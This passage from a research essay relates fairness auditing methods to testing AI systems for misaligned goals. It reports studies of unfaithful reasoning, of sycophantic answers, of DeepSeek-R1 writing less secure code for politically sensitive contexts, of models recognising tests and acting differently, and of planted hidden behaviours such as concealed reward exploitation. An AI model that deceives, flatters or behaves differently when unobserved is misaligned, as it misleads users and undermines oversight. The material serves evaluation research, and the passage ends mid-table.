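Some biases remain after accounting for the baseline. Yang and colleagues asked two Qwen models whether each of 4,472 biographies described a professor or a nurse, the same two professions as in the SHIFT experiment. Making the subject of a biography female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which would reduce its probability from 50% to 38% if the model had considered the two professions equally likely. But the models were usually so confident that few answers changed. For the larger model, the gender swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the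 paraphrase did.

Some of the negative results may reflect small samples. A paraphrase can also change the meaning slightly, especially in a medical description, which raises the baseline that the gender edit must exceed. Yang and colleagues therefore take a negative result to mean only that the test could not distinguish the edit from rewording, not that gender has no effect.

This seems to undermine the hiring audits less, because Karvonen and Marks, like Arcuschin and colleagues, measure whether the changed answers favour one side, whereas the comparison of 14.9% with 14.1% counts changes in either direction. In the loan example, a model that was merely unstable would flip about as many decisions one way as the other, and McNemar's test would usually show no significant difference.

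But rewording can also push decisions in one direction. Yang and colleagues repeated an older audit in which GPT-2 Large decided whether to give patients pain relief. The average probability of refusing treatment differed significantly in 5 of 28 comparisons between demographic groups, and in 4 of those 5, a paraphrase also changed that probability significantly. Neither hiring audit included a paraphrase baseline, so other evidence is needed to rule out rewording as the explanation for their results.

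There is evidence that race and gender, rather than incidental wording, cause the gaps. Karvonen and Marks found that the gaps in the open models mostly disappeared when they neutralised race and gender in the models' activations, which would be surprising if incidental wording had caused them. Arcuschin and colleagues signalled gender through names, pronouns and explicit labels, and the biases they found always went in the same direction.

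Their other findings are less secure. They rewrote the edits for nine hiring factors three times and measured the effects on Gemma 3 12B. The four factors that the method had flagged in earlier runs changed acceptance by an average of 1.6 points, while the five unflagged factors changed it by 2.0. Some of the unflagged factors were genuine merits, such as willingness to relocate, so it isn't surprising that they had an effect. Still, a factor that the method misses may matter as much as one it flags. A paraphrase baseline would also help show how much of a two-point gain comes from adding almost any favourable line to a résumé.

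### Whether the reasoning names what changed the answer

Researchers use the same design to test whether a chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it reflects what drove the answer. They add a cue to a question, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours one option. If the answer changes to match the cue, the cue's influence should appear in a faithful chain of thought. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues drew wide attention to unfaithful reasoning by showing that models often argue for the answer a cue suggests without acknowledging the cue.

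Training models to reason at length seems to help them report artificial cues but may not help them report ordinary biases. James Chua and Owain Evans found that reasoning models acknowledged artificial cues 59% of the time, compared with 7% for other models. Arcuschin and colleagues used their loan applications to compare a reasoning model with an ordinary one built from the same base model. Both models cited about 97% of the factors that significantly affected their decisions, and each had three biases it didn't mention. An inserted cue may be easier for a model to report than an association it absorbed during training.

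Karvonen and Marks suggest that faithfulness also depends on the task. A model may need written reasoning to solve a hard problem, but it can judge a résumé without any and still produce a plausible justification. That gives some hope for monitoring a system that has to plan many steps ahead, because it might have to write down more of its plan.

Developers can also train for faithfulness directly. The method that Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, introduce starts with a question that contains a cue and the same question without it. The model answers both. A second model, the simulator, reads the first model's reasoning and answer for the question with the cue and tries to predict its answer to the other version. The reasoning gets a score of

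F = 1 if g(x, r, y, x′) = y′, otherwise 0

where x is the question with the cue, r the reasoning, y the answer, x′ the question without the cue and y′ the model's answer to it. The function g gives the simulator's prediction. If the reasoning scores 0, the model rewrites it, with up to ten attempts, until the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the faithful versions more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely.

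Hase and Potts trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. After training, a monitor could identify 87% of cue-driven answers from the model's reasoning, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. The improvement extended to kinds of cue left out of training.

In one example, a user asks whether it was morally unacceptable to eat their husband's last donut, and adds that they think the answer is no. Without that opinion in the prompt, the model answers "yes". Before training, it followed the user's opinion but defended "no" on the merits. After training, it argued for "yes", then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered "no". The training made the model's flattery visible but did not reduce it. This is by design, since the method rewards the model for disclosing a cue's influence, regardless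 of which cues it follows.

The gains were much smaller outside this setting. On a Qwen model, a score combining detection and false alarms rose from 34% to 72% for cues that favoured an answer, but from 53% to 57% for cues that warned against one. Hase and Potts also tried more varied edits, such as reversing a question or asking it about something else. These improved the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets this was because the answers had become easier to predict rather than because the reasoning had become more informative. Training on either cues or these broader edits did not carry over to the other.

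The method can correct unfaithful reasoning only where the developers can construct a suitable pair. With the weather reporter, if the evaluator's opinion appears in the prompt, they can remove it and check whether the system's stated reasoning mentions its influence. But the evaluation simulator infers the evaluator's verdict from the temperature and rainfall, and the developers can't delete that inference from the input. They could vary something the evaluator overlooks, such as the wind, but they would first have to know that the wind mattered.

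### From single decisions to goals

Paired-input tests can show that a model's decisions depend on a particular cue, but only if a person or another model has suggested that cue and changing it affects the decisions more than rewording the input does. For a loan decision, this may be all an auditor needs. An agent's goal is harder to test because it shows in the pattern across many decisions.

In CoinRun, an auditor could pause the game, move the coin and compare the agent's next action in the two versions. From most positions, an agent heading for the coin and one heading for the end of the level would both move right. Their actions would differ only near the coin or after they had passed it. An auditor who tested at one of those points would learn that the agent ignores the coin, but would need more comparisons to find out what it was heading for instead.

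Comparing whole runs would catch differences that comparing single actions would miss, but it would make Yang and colleagues' criticism more serious. A language-model agent that words its first search query differently may find different pages and then make a different plan. After fifty steps, a harmless paraphrase might have changed the result as much as the cue did. The auditor would therefore need many runs of each version, and a model that detected the audit might still behave well in all of them.

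In a résumé audit, a changed decision is the sign of trouble. A system pursuing a goal changes its actions whenever its circumstances change, so an auditor looking for the goal should look for what stays the same. One example is the agent that learned to follow another bot around a set of coloured spheres. If the auditor changes the order in which the bot visits the spheres, most of the agent's moves change too. Comparing the moves one by one would show that they depend on the bot's position, but that is also true of an agent that follows the bot only while it is right. The two agents behave differently when the bot goes wrong and the penalties begin, so the auditor has to watch long enough to see whether the agent keeps following.

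## Disparate impact tests and comparisons between contexts

A disparate impact test compares how often each group received a good outcome, so it needs only records of past decisions, whereas a paired-input test requires an auditor to submit the same case to a system twice. Alignment researchers can compare situations in the same way, for instance by checking whether an AI agent breaks its instructions more often when nobody seems to be watching.

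### The legal test

The test comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. Duke Power, an electricity company, required a high school diploma and certain intelligence test scores for some of its jobs. These requirements did not mention race but were strongly correlated with it, and the company had not shown that they had much to do with job performance. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) describes the ruling against the company as the origin of the legal doctrine of disparate impact, under which a practice can be illegal even if nobody intended to discriminate.

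The test that grew out of the case has four steps:

1. Compare the share of applicants that the employer selects from each group.
2. Decide whether the gap needs an explanation. Under the four-fifths rule, it generally does if one group's rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate.
3. Hear the employer's justification, which is usually that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business.
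4. Look for a less discriminatory alternative. Applicants can defeat a good justification by showing that another practice would serve the employer equally well with a smaller gap.

Suppose an employer hires 60 of 100 applicants from group 1 and 42 of 100 from group 2. The ratio of the two rates is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70, so the employer fails the four-fifths rule. To check whether chance could explain the gap, a statistician combines the groups, which gives an overall hiring rate of 51%, and calculates

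z = (0.60 − 0.42) / √(0.51 × 0.49 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 2.55

If applicants from both groups had the same chance of getting a job, a gap at least this large would appear about 1% of the time.

The ratio and the significance test can give conflicting results. Hiring 6 of 10 people from one group and 4 of 10 from another gives a ratio of 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule, but chance often produces gaps like that. Hiring 6,000 of 10,000 and 5,400 of 10,000 gives a ratio of 0.90, which passes, but chance almost certainly doesn't explain the difference of 600 people. Under the rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a ratio below four fifths may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, and a ratio above it may count if the difference is both statistically and practically significant.

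In April 2025, Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), directed US agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. In June 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the federal guidelines on disparate impact in hiring are unconstitutional. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) that employers can still lose such cases in court because the opinion lacks the force of law.

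### Predicting the group from other features

Employers often keep their hiring algorithms secret, so Feldman and colleagues devised a test that needs only the applicants' data. The auditor trains a classifier to guess each applicant's group from their other features, then calculates its balanced error rate, the average of its error rates on the two groups:

BER = ½ [P(guess 2 | group 1) + P(guess 1 | group 2)]

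Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect guessing gives 0.

This is connected to hiring because every hiring decision can double as a guess about the applicant's group. Suppose someone guesses that everyone the employer hired is from group 1 and everyone it rejected is from group 2. In the example, the guess is wrong for 40% of group 1 and 42% of group 2, so the balanced error rate is 0.41. If the employer had hired 48 people from group 2, exactly four fifths of 60, the error rate would have been 0.44. For an employer that hires a share β of group 2, the borderline value is

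½ − β/8

which is also 0.44 when β is 0.48. If no classifier can get below this value, then no rule that uses these features and hires the same share of group 2 can violate the four-fifths rule. The auditor can therefore clear the employer without ever seeing the algorithm. As Feldman and colleagues point out, better classifiers make the test more sensitive, so the same progress that lets an algorithm pick up subtle biases also helps an auditor find them.

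A low error rate means only that someone could build a discriminatory rule from the features, and the employer may not have done so.

The test is also weak when an employer hires very few people. If it hires 2 in 1,000 from group 1 and 1 in 1,000 from group 2, the ratio of hiring rates is only 0.50, but predicting an applicant's group from the decisions gives a balanced error rate of 0.4995, hardly better than tossing a coin. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) includes a proof that this can happen however severe the disparity is. Tests for rare misbehaviour in AI systems have the same weakness.

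### When fairness criteria conflict

Comparing something other than selection rates can lead to the opposite conclusion. The two sides in the COMPAS dispute relied on different comparisons, and both had their figures right. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) cites proofs by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues that real decisions generally cannot satisfy several such fairness criteria at once, even approximately.

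Chouldechova's proof follows from a short identity. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends (its base rate), v the share of flagged people who reoffend, and s the share of reoffenders that the tool flags. Then the share of non-reoffenders that the tool wrongly flags is

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × s

If v and s are the same for both groups but p is not, the false positive rates have to differ. The following invented figures show by how much:

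| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 75 (15%) | 30 (3.75%) |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 80% | 80% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the tool catches the same share of reoffenders in each. But people who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in group 1 as in the other group. All three rates can be equal across groups only if the groups have the same base rate or the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

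Base rates differ between an AI system's contexts too. If one group of users sends more dangerous requests, an assistant should refuse that group more often, so a gap in refusal rates may be harmless. This problem is smaller for behaviour that is never acceptable, such as deliberately putting a security flaw in someone's code, because the right rate is zero in every context and the tester does not have to choose between criteria.

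### From groups to contexts

A disparate impact test becomes an alignment test when the tester replaces groups with contexts and compares how often the system behaves badly in each. The tester can compare tasks with and without signs that someone will check the system's work, or compare principals, the people or organisations the system acts for.

The legal steps carry over fairly well. After finding a gap, the tester has to consider whether there is a good reason for it, since a medical assistant might reasonably speak more bluntly to doctors than to patients. If there isn't, developers can look for a version of the system that does the job equally well without the gap. The tester also doesn't have to establish intent, which suits Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, since that definition also depends on behaviour.

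This kind of comparison could reveal the CoinRun agent's wrong goal, but only if the tester thought to move the coin. The contexts should also be equally difficult, because otherwise a gap might only mean that one set of tasks is harder.

### Training that helps in one context and hurts in another

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) controlled for difficulty by using the same multiple-choice questions in both contexts. They put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of each question, then trained Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, on 1,500 example answers by two invented characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the reverse. Each answer begins with the character's name, which shows which one the model is imitating.

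After this training, the model answered as Alice and as Bob about half the time each. Its accuracy was 0.40 under either label, so a tester comparing the labels would have found no gap.

Barzdukas and colleagues next trained the model with reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, and accuracy under label B fell from 0.40 to zero. The model now answered as Alice almost every time. It could still answer the questions, since they were the same under both labels. Training on label B instead gave similar results with the labels reversed.

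They explain this by treating the model as a mixture of policies, where a policy is a way of responding to every possible input:

π(y | x) = Σᵢ wᵢ πᵢ(y | x)

In this formula, x is the question, y is the answer, and wᵢ is the weight of policy i. If policy i earns an average reward of rᵢ, the mixture earns Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that if training changes only the weights, every policy that earns less than the highest reward eventually loses all its weight. For example, if Alice gets 60% of questions right under label A and Bob refuses them all, an even mixture scores 0.30, and the score rises to 0.60 as Bob's weight falls to zero. Preliminary tests that sampled the model's answers at random showed this rise. The main results begin at 0.40 because the main tests always used the model's most probable output, which seems to magnify small imbalances in the mixture.

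A second part of the proof is more relevant to misgeneralized goals. If two policies both earn the highest reward, training increases the lead of the one that starts with more weight. In this simplified model, if one policy pursues the intended goal and the other pursues an unintended goal that coincides with it throughout training, further training favors the unintended policy whenever it starts ahead.

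The pattern also appeared in larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, and when two different sets of questions replaced the labels. In another version, where the labels were years, training on tasks from 2025 improved the model on those tasks but left it underperforming on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks did not help with 2027 tasks. Developers who plan to correct a system by continually training it on recent tasks might therefore always find that it underperforms on the next ones.

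Barzdukas and colleagues built their model to contain both policies, so the experiment shows that this failure is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary training. It is still a reason to repeat comparisons after each round of training, because a tester who compared the labels only before reinforcement learning would have approved a model that later refused every question under label B.

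### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports an example from a model in public use. CrowdStrike, a US cybersecurity company, tested DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in January 2025. The researchers gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied its standing instructions, which sometimes named the organisation or place the code was for, though this was irrelevant to the tasks. The model attempted each task five times under each of 121 versions of the instructions, producing 250 responses per version.

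With no added details, 19% of the responses contained vulnerable code. When the instructions described an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% (27.2 / 19 = 1.43), though CrowdStrike calls it almost 50%.

The gap passes or fails the four-fifths rule depending on which outcome a tester counts. The model wrote code without such flaws 72.8% of the time for the Tibetan system and 81% of the time otherwise, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. The corresponding rates of vulnerable code were 27.2% and 19%, and dividing the smaller by the larger gives 0.70, which fails. A tester has to decide in advance whether to compare successes or failures, and comparing failures makes more sense for dangerous behaviour.

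The Tibetan figure alone is weak evidence. If the baseline also came from 250 responses, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. That would be reasonable evidence from a single comparison, but 120 versions are being compared with the baseline, and the usual correction for multiple comparisons lowers the significance threshold from 5% to about 0.04%. Five attempts at the same task are also less informative than one attempt at each of five different tasks.

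The broader pattern is more convincing. CrowdStrike reports that the model wrote significantly less secure code when the instructions mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, which the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. Before refusing in one line, it often wrote a detailed plan for the code in its chain of thought.

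Another language model judged whether the code was secure. It agreed with a human expert on 91% of a sample of 85 responses, so its error rate was about as large as the gap between Tibet and the baseline. Errors that were equally common in both contexts would make the gap look smaller. Errors could produce a false gap only if the judge was more likely to label code insecure because it mentioned Tibet.

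CrowdStrike does not know why the gap exists. It thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to write insecure code, and suggests that training on approved political values may have led the model to associate certain names with negative qualities. Comparing rates cannot distinguish such an association from a goal of harming particular users. To do that, a tester would need inputs for which the two explanations predict different results, such as tasks where a flaw in one place would do much more damage than a flaw in another. An association should scatter flaws across both places, while a system that aimed to do harm would concentrate them where they would do the most damage.

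### The cost of rare behaviour

DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code often enough for 250 responses to contain dozens of examples. The worst things a capable system might do are likely to be much rarer, and comparing rare events takes many more trials. For two contexts with rates p₁ and p₂, the number of trials needed in each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

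The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the tester an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power).

| Rates in the two contexts | Trials per context |
|---|---|
| 60% and 42% | 118 |
| 27.2% and 19% | 411 |
| 2 in 100 and 1 in 100 | 2,316 |
| 2 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000 | about 23,500 |
| 2 in 10,000 and 1 in 10,000 | about 235,000 |

Detecting a difference between contexts depends mostly on the number of incidents. With 235,000 trials in each context, a tester would expect about 24 incidents in one and 47 in the other. With far fewer incidents, it is hard to distinguish a doubled rate from chance. If each trial were a one-hour agent task, the 470,000 trials would take about 54 years of running time, although developers can run many agents at once.

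The four-fifths rule would be useless here if a tester applied it to the rate of good behaviour. The system behaves well 99.99% of the time in one context and 99.98% in the other, so the ratio is almost exactly 1 even though incidents are twice as common in the second.

If a behaviour should never happen, testers can save effort by showing that its rate is low in each context instead of comparing the two rates. If a system completes about 30,000 independent trials in a context without an incident, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate there is below 1 in 10,000. The trials have to resemble what the system will face in that context. Testers who ran 50 prompts 600 times each would learn little about how the system responds to other prompts.

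### When the model can recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is the hardest case because a tester who wants to compare a model's behaviour in tests and in real use may be unable to recreate real use. The tester can tell the model that nobody is watching, but the model is still in a test and may recognise that.

The reasoning of Feldman and colleagues gives a limit on how far behaviour can differ between tests and real use. If a model misbehaves more often in one than in the other, then its misbehaviour is a clue to which one it is in, just as a hiring decision is a clue to an applicant's group. The difference between the two rates can therefore be at most

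1 − 2 × BER

where BER is the lowest balanced error rate with which any classifier could tell test inputs from real ones. If the best classifier has an error rate of 0.45, a model that never misbehaves in tests could still misbehave in up to 10% of real cases. To guarantee a difference of no more than 1 in 10,000, the error rate would have to be at least 0.49995. The tester also can't be sure of having found the best classifier, since a capable model may notice differences that the tester's own classifiers miss. More realistic tests can therefore rule out a large difference, but it would be very hard to make them realistic enough to rule out a small one.

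The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

The easiest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model mentions in its chain of thought that it may be in a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which examines whether models exploit flaws in their tasks, found that leading models very rarely mentioned this possibility in its tests. But the researchers think models are probably sometimes aware of a test without revealing it, so the count is at best a lower limit.

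*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises research on how awareness develops during training. Bharadwaj and Kirk studied versions of OLMo-3, an open model, from different stages of training. After its initial training on general text, the model almost never mentioned being in a test. Such mentions became much more common after training on example answers, fell after training on preferences between pairs of answers, and rose again after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Aranguri and Bloom found that extending this last stage alone roughly doubled the mentions. A newer model might therefore seem safer than an older one partly because it recognises more tests.

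Researchers disagree about how much this awareness changes behaviour. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that stated awareness had only a limited effect on open reasoning models' behaviour on benchmarks. But Aranguri and Bloom found that it made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. Schoen and colleagues reported that models took fewer covert actions (actions hidden from their users or developers) when they reasoned about being in a test. All three findings could be right, since the teams studied different models and different behaviour. Awareness may also matter most for covert actions, because being observed makes them more likely to be discovered.

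Other research summarised in the same paper makes this harder to measure. Models that had learned in training how evaluations are designed scored as safer on safety benchmarks without mentioning a test. Removing the answers in which a model mentions a test would not correct for such an effect.

In 2025, Anthropic tried to correct for Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested by steering its internal activations away from the pattern associated with saying that it was in a test. In some cases, this made the model more likely to take misaligned actions in honeypot scenarios, which are staged opportunities to misbehave. The tests without steering had therefore probably underestimated the model's tendency to misbehave in those cases. Steering approximates the missing context, but it may also disrupt the model in other ways. A tester would need to compare its effect with that of an unrelated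 change of the same size, much as Yang and colleagues compare an edit with a paraphrase.

Steering could also suppress only the statement "this is a test" while leaving the recognition in place. To study this, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to produce the section sign whenever it recognises a test, and never to mention the test in words. A judge that reads the model's answers would not take the symbol for a sign of awareness, but the researchers know what it means and can use it to check methods for detecting unspoken awareness. The model learned this signal through special training, so a method that works on it might still fail on awareness that arises naturally.

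Records of real use can supply part of the missing context. If developers can recognise bad behaviour in those records, they can compare its rate with the rate in tests. A gap would be strong evidence that the tests are unrepresentative. But such records can't show what an agent would do the first time it could switch off its own monitoring.

### What equal rates leave out

Passing a comparison may not mean much for the people affected. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. Companies advertise that their hiring software has passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let independent auditors check whether the software predicts job performance. One tool gave a candidate's video a much higher score after testers digitally added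 a bookshelf to the background. Even software that chose candidates by lottery would, on average, select every group at the same rate.

Results also depend on the people who use an algorithm. Narayanan cites research on Kentucky, where introducing a tool for predicting defendants' risk benefited white defendants more than Black ones. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas.

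An AI model that wrote vulnerable code 30% of the time in every context would pass any comparison between contexts, even though it would write such code more often than DeepSeek-R1 does. Whether the flaws harmed anyone would depend on how carefully programmers checked the code.

But Narayanan's argument is weaker against alignment tests than against fairness certificates, because Narayanan accepts fairness metrics as diagnostics and objects to treating them as constraints that a system must satisfy. An alignment tester who finds a gap between contexts uses it as a diagnostic, since the gap is evidence that the system responds to something it should ignore. The gap would be worth investigating even if nobody had been harmed yet. The argument is stronger against a developer who treats the absence of a gap as proof that the system is aligned.

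Raghavan and Kim (2026) point out that a court compares selection rates after the fact, to decide whether a practice deserves more scrutiny, while a developer may use the same comparison as a target during training. Training toward that target could hide a misgeneralized goal. If developers train a system until its rates match in every context they can test, the match is no longer strong evidence about contexts they can't test.

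Anthis and colleagues make a different objection, that criteria for comparing groups fit general-purpose models badly. A court that uses a tool like COMPAS can check it on the local population, but a language model has no single population of users or tasks. There is also no single list of attributes that it should always ignore, since a lender should disregard an applicant's gender but a doctor may need to know a patient's. They conclude that nobody can make a general-purpose model fair across all its uses, even by a single demanding criterion, though they acknowledge that they have not proved this mathematically. They recommend testing models in specific contexts instead.

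They also point out that a system made of fair parts can be unfair. Similarly, a system's error rate can differ between two contexts even when each part's error rate is the same in both. Suppose that in both contexts, one model writes code and makes a serious mistake in 10% of files, and another reviews the code and misses any mistakes in 10% of files. If their failures are independent in the first context, about 1% of files end up with an undetected mistake. If they always fail on the same files in the second, 10% do. Testing each model separately would not reveal this difference, so a tester has to compare the whole system's error rates.

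The objection about populations is weaker for alignment than for fairness, because some behaviour is wrong in any context. A tester does not need to know who uses a coding model to decide that it shouldn't insert security flaws. The number of possible contexts is a bigger problem. CrowdStrike's 121 versions of the instructions allow 7,260 pairwise comparisons, yet they cover only one kind of task and one kind of detail. CrowdStrike chose political subjects because it could partly anticipate a bias there. The company suggests that other models may react similarly to their own trigger words.

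## Searching for an unwanted goal that nobody has named

Testers can find a gap between groups or contexts only if they think to compare them. Fairness researchers ran into this limit when they noticed that a model can treat every listed group equally and still mistreat people who belong to two of them at once. They responded with algorithms that search for the mistreated group. Auditors of language models face a harder search because they may have to find both the unwanted behaviour and the circumstances in which it appears.

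### Passing on race and on sex but failing on a combination

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give an example with two attributes. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women among its applicants, and approves only the Black men and the white women:

| Approval rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
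| Black applicants | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White applicants | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All applicants | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who compares men with women, and then Black applicants with white ones, can find no gap in either comparison even when there are gaps between combinations of sex and race. Milder versions of this problem occur with real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a follow-up study in which common methods for making classifiers fair often equalised results for single attributes but left substantial gaps for combinations.

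The auditor could list the combinations too, but their number grows quickly. With d yes-or-no attributes, there are 2^d ways to choose which ones a group's members must have, so 20 attributes give more than a million groups and 30 give more than a billion. Nor can an auditor demand fairness for every conceivable group, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group made up of the people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore have the auditor choose a class of groups with simple descriptions, and they score the unfairness to each group g as

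α(g) × β(g)

where α is the group's share of the population and β is the gap between its approval rate and the overall rate. For women, the score is 0.5 × 0 = 0. For Black women, it is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The classifier fails if any group in the class scores above a chosen threshold. Multiplying by α stops the auditor from chasing chance gaps in tiny groups, but it also means that a lender could refuse everyone in a group that makes up 1% of applicants and score only 0.005.

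### Why the search is hard

The main obstacle is computing which of the 2^d groups has the largest gap. Kearns and colleagues prove that this is as hard as a problem called weak agnostic learning. The amount of data is less of an obstacle, since the number of examples needed to estimate all the gaps grows only in proportion to d.

In weak agnostic learning, an algorithm receives examples labelled 0 or 1 and a class of simple rules for predicting the labels. If some rule in the class is wrong at most ½ − ε of the time, the algorithm must find a rule that is wrong at most ½ − ε′ of the time, where ε′ is above zero but may be smaller than ε. The learning is "agnostic" because nobody assumes that any rule fits the labels well, and "weak" because the algorithm only has to do somewhat better than guessing.

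The auditor can turn an audit into a learning problem by using the lender's decisions as the labels and group membership as the rule for predicting them. In the example, predicting that the lender refuses Black women and approves everyone else is right 75% of the time, while predicting from sex alone is right 50% of the time. In general, if the lender treats a group unusually, knowing who belongs to it helps predict the decisions. Conversely, if a rule predicts the decisions better than guessing, the lender is treating either the group it picks out or everyone outside that group unusually.

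Weak agnostic learning is hard even for simple classes of rules, such as combinations of yes-or-no attributes. Under standard assumptions, then, no algorithm can be sure of finding an unfair group in a reasonable time on every possible dataset. But ordinary learning methods often do well on real datasets.

Kearns and colleagues tried this on records of 1,994 US communities, predicting which had high rates of violent crime. One algorithm trained the classifier while another used linear regression to look for groups, defined by 18 mostly race-related attributes, with unusual rates of false alarms. Whenever the second algorithm found such a group, the first had to take it into account. The resulting classifiers ranged from one with a 12% error rate and an unfairness score of 0.025 to one with a 21% error rate and a score of zero. Always predicting low crime would have given a 30% error rate.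 A score of zero means only that the regression found no unfair group, and the regression is not guaranteed to find one that exists.

### Finding a group and correcting it

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar search to correct predictions. A predictor is calibrated for a group if about 60% of the members it gives a 60% chance of repaying do repay, and likewise for every other percentage. It is multicalibrated if this holds for every group in a large class, including groups that overlap.

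Suppose the lender's applicants are again split evenly into four combinations of race and sex. This time, 80% of Black men and white women would repay, and 40% of Black women and white men. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Predict 50% for everyone.
2. Look for a group whose average prediction is wrong. Men repay 60% of the time, so raise their predictions to 60%, and do the same for women. The predictions are now right on average for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants.
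3. Keep looking. Black women have a prediction of 60% but repay 40% of the time, so lower their prediction to 40%. Correct the other three combinations in the same way.
4. Stop when no group in the class has a wrong average.

The process has to end because each correction brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities. If a group's average is off by δ, correcting it reduces the total squared error by δ² times the size of the group. Suppose the algorithm ignores gaps below 0.1 and groups with less than 10% of the population. Each correction then lowers the average squared error by at least 0.1² × 0.1 = 0.001. The average starts at 0.25 or less, so there can be at most 250 corrections, however many groups are in the class. (This assumes exact averages and compares whole groups. The full algorithm also divides each group by predicted percentage, which takes more corrections.)

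Multicalibration tends to improve accuracy, whereas requiring equal approval rates can reduce it. The search is the slow part because the basic algorithm checks every group in the class, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that searching much faster is, in general, as hard as weak agnostic learning.

### What the fairness methods need

Neither method requires anyone to suspect Black women in particular. But the auditor needs attributes that an algorithm can use to build candidate groups, and some measure of error for each person. A lender has the attributes in its application forms and can measure error using its repayment records.

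Such a search would find nothing in the original CoinRun levels, where the coin's position never varied. If the levels varied in dozens of ways, including the coin's position, the search could show that the agent's failures were concentrated in levels where the coin was far from the end, even if nobody had thought about the coin. This would improve on comparing contexts that a tester chooses by hand. The tester would still need to know that the agent was supposed to get the coin, because otherwise there would be no failures to count.

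The same approach could work for a language model if developers scored thousands of its conversations for some kind of bad behaviour and trained a classifier to predict the scores from the circumstances. But if nobody has named the unwanted goal, developers do not know what to score. The hardness results show that finding the right combination of circumstances can be intractable even with a score, and it can hardly be easier without one. However, those results apply to an auditor who only receives a sample of past decisions. An auditor of a language model can also choose the inputs, question the model and look inside it, so the practical question is how much this extra access helps.

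### Audits of models with planted flaws

Researchers measure how well auditors do with hidden-behaviour models, which are deliberately trained to have a known flaw. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which Samuel Marks and others trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and conceal that objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. In another game that year, teams that could only query the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

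People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and gave it many more models to examine. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters the user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic.

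Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each of fourteen behaviours in two ways. Some models learned from 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown it. Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to. One method used only examples of answers that revealed nothing, and the other also penalised the original confessions. Training a model for each combination of behaviour and methods produced 56 models.

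The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could chat with the model under investigation in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also had an additional tool. After investigating, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct. There were 16 audits for each combination of model and configuration, or 11,648 in all.

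| Addition to plain chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
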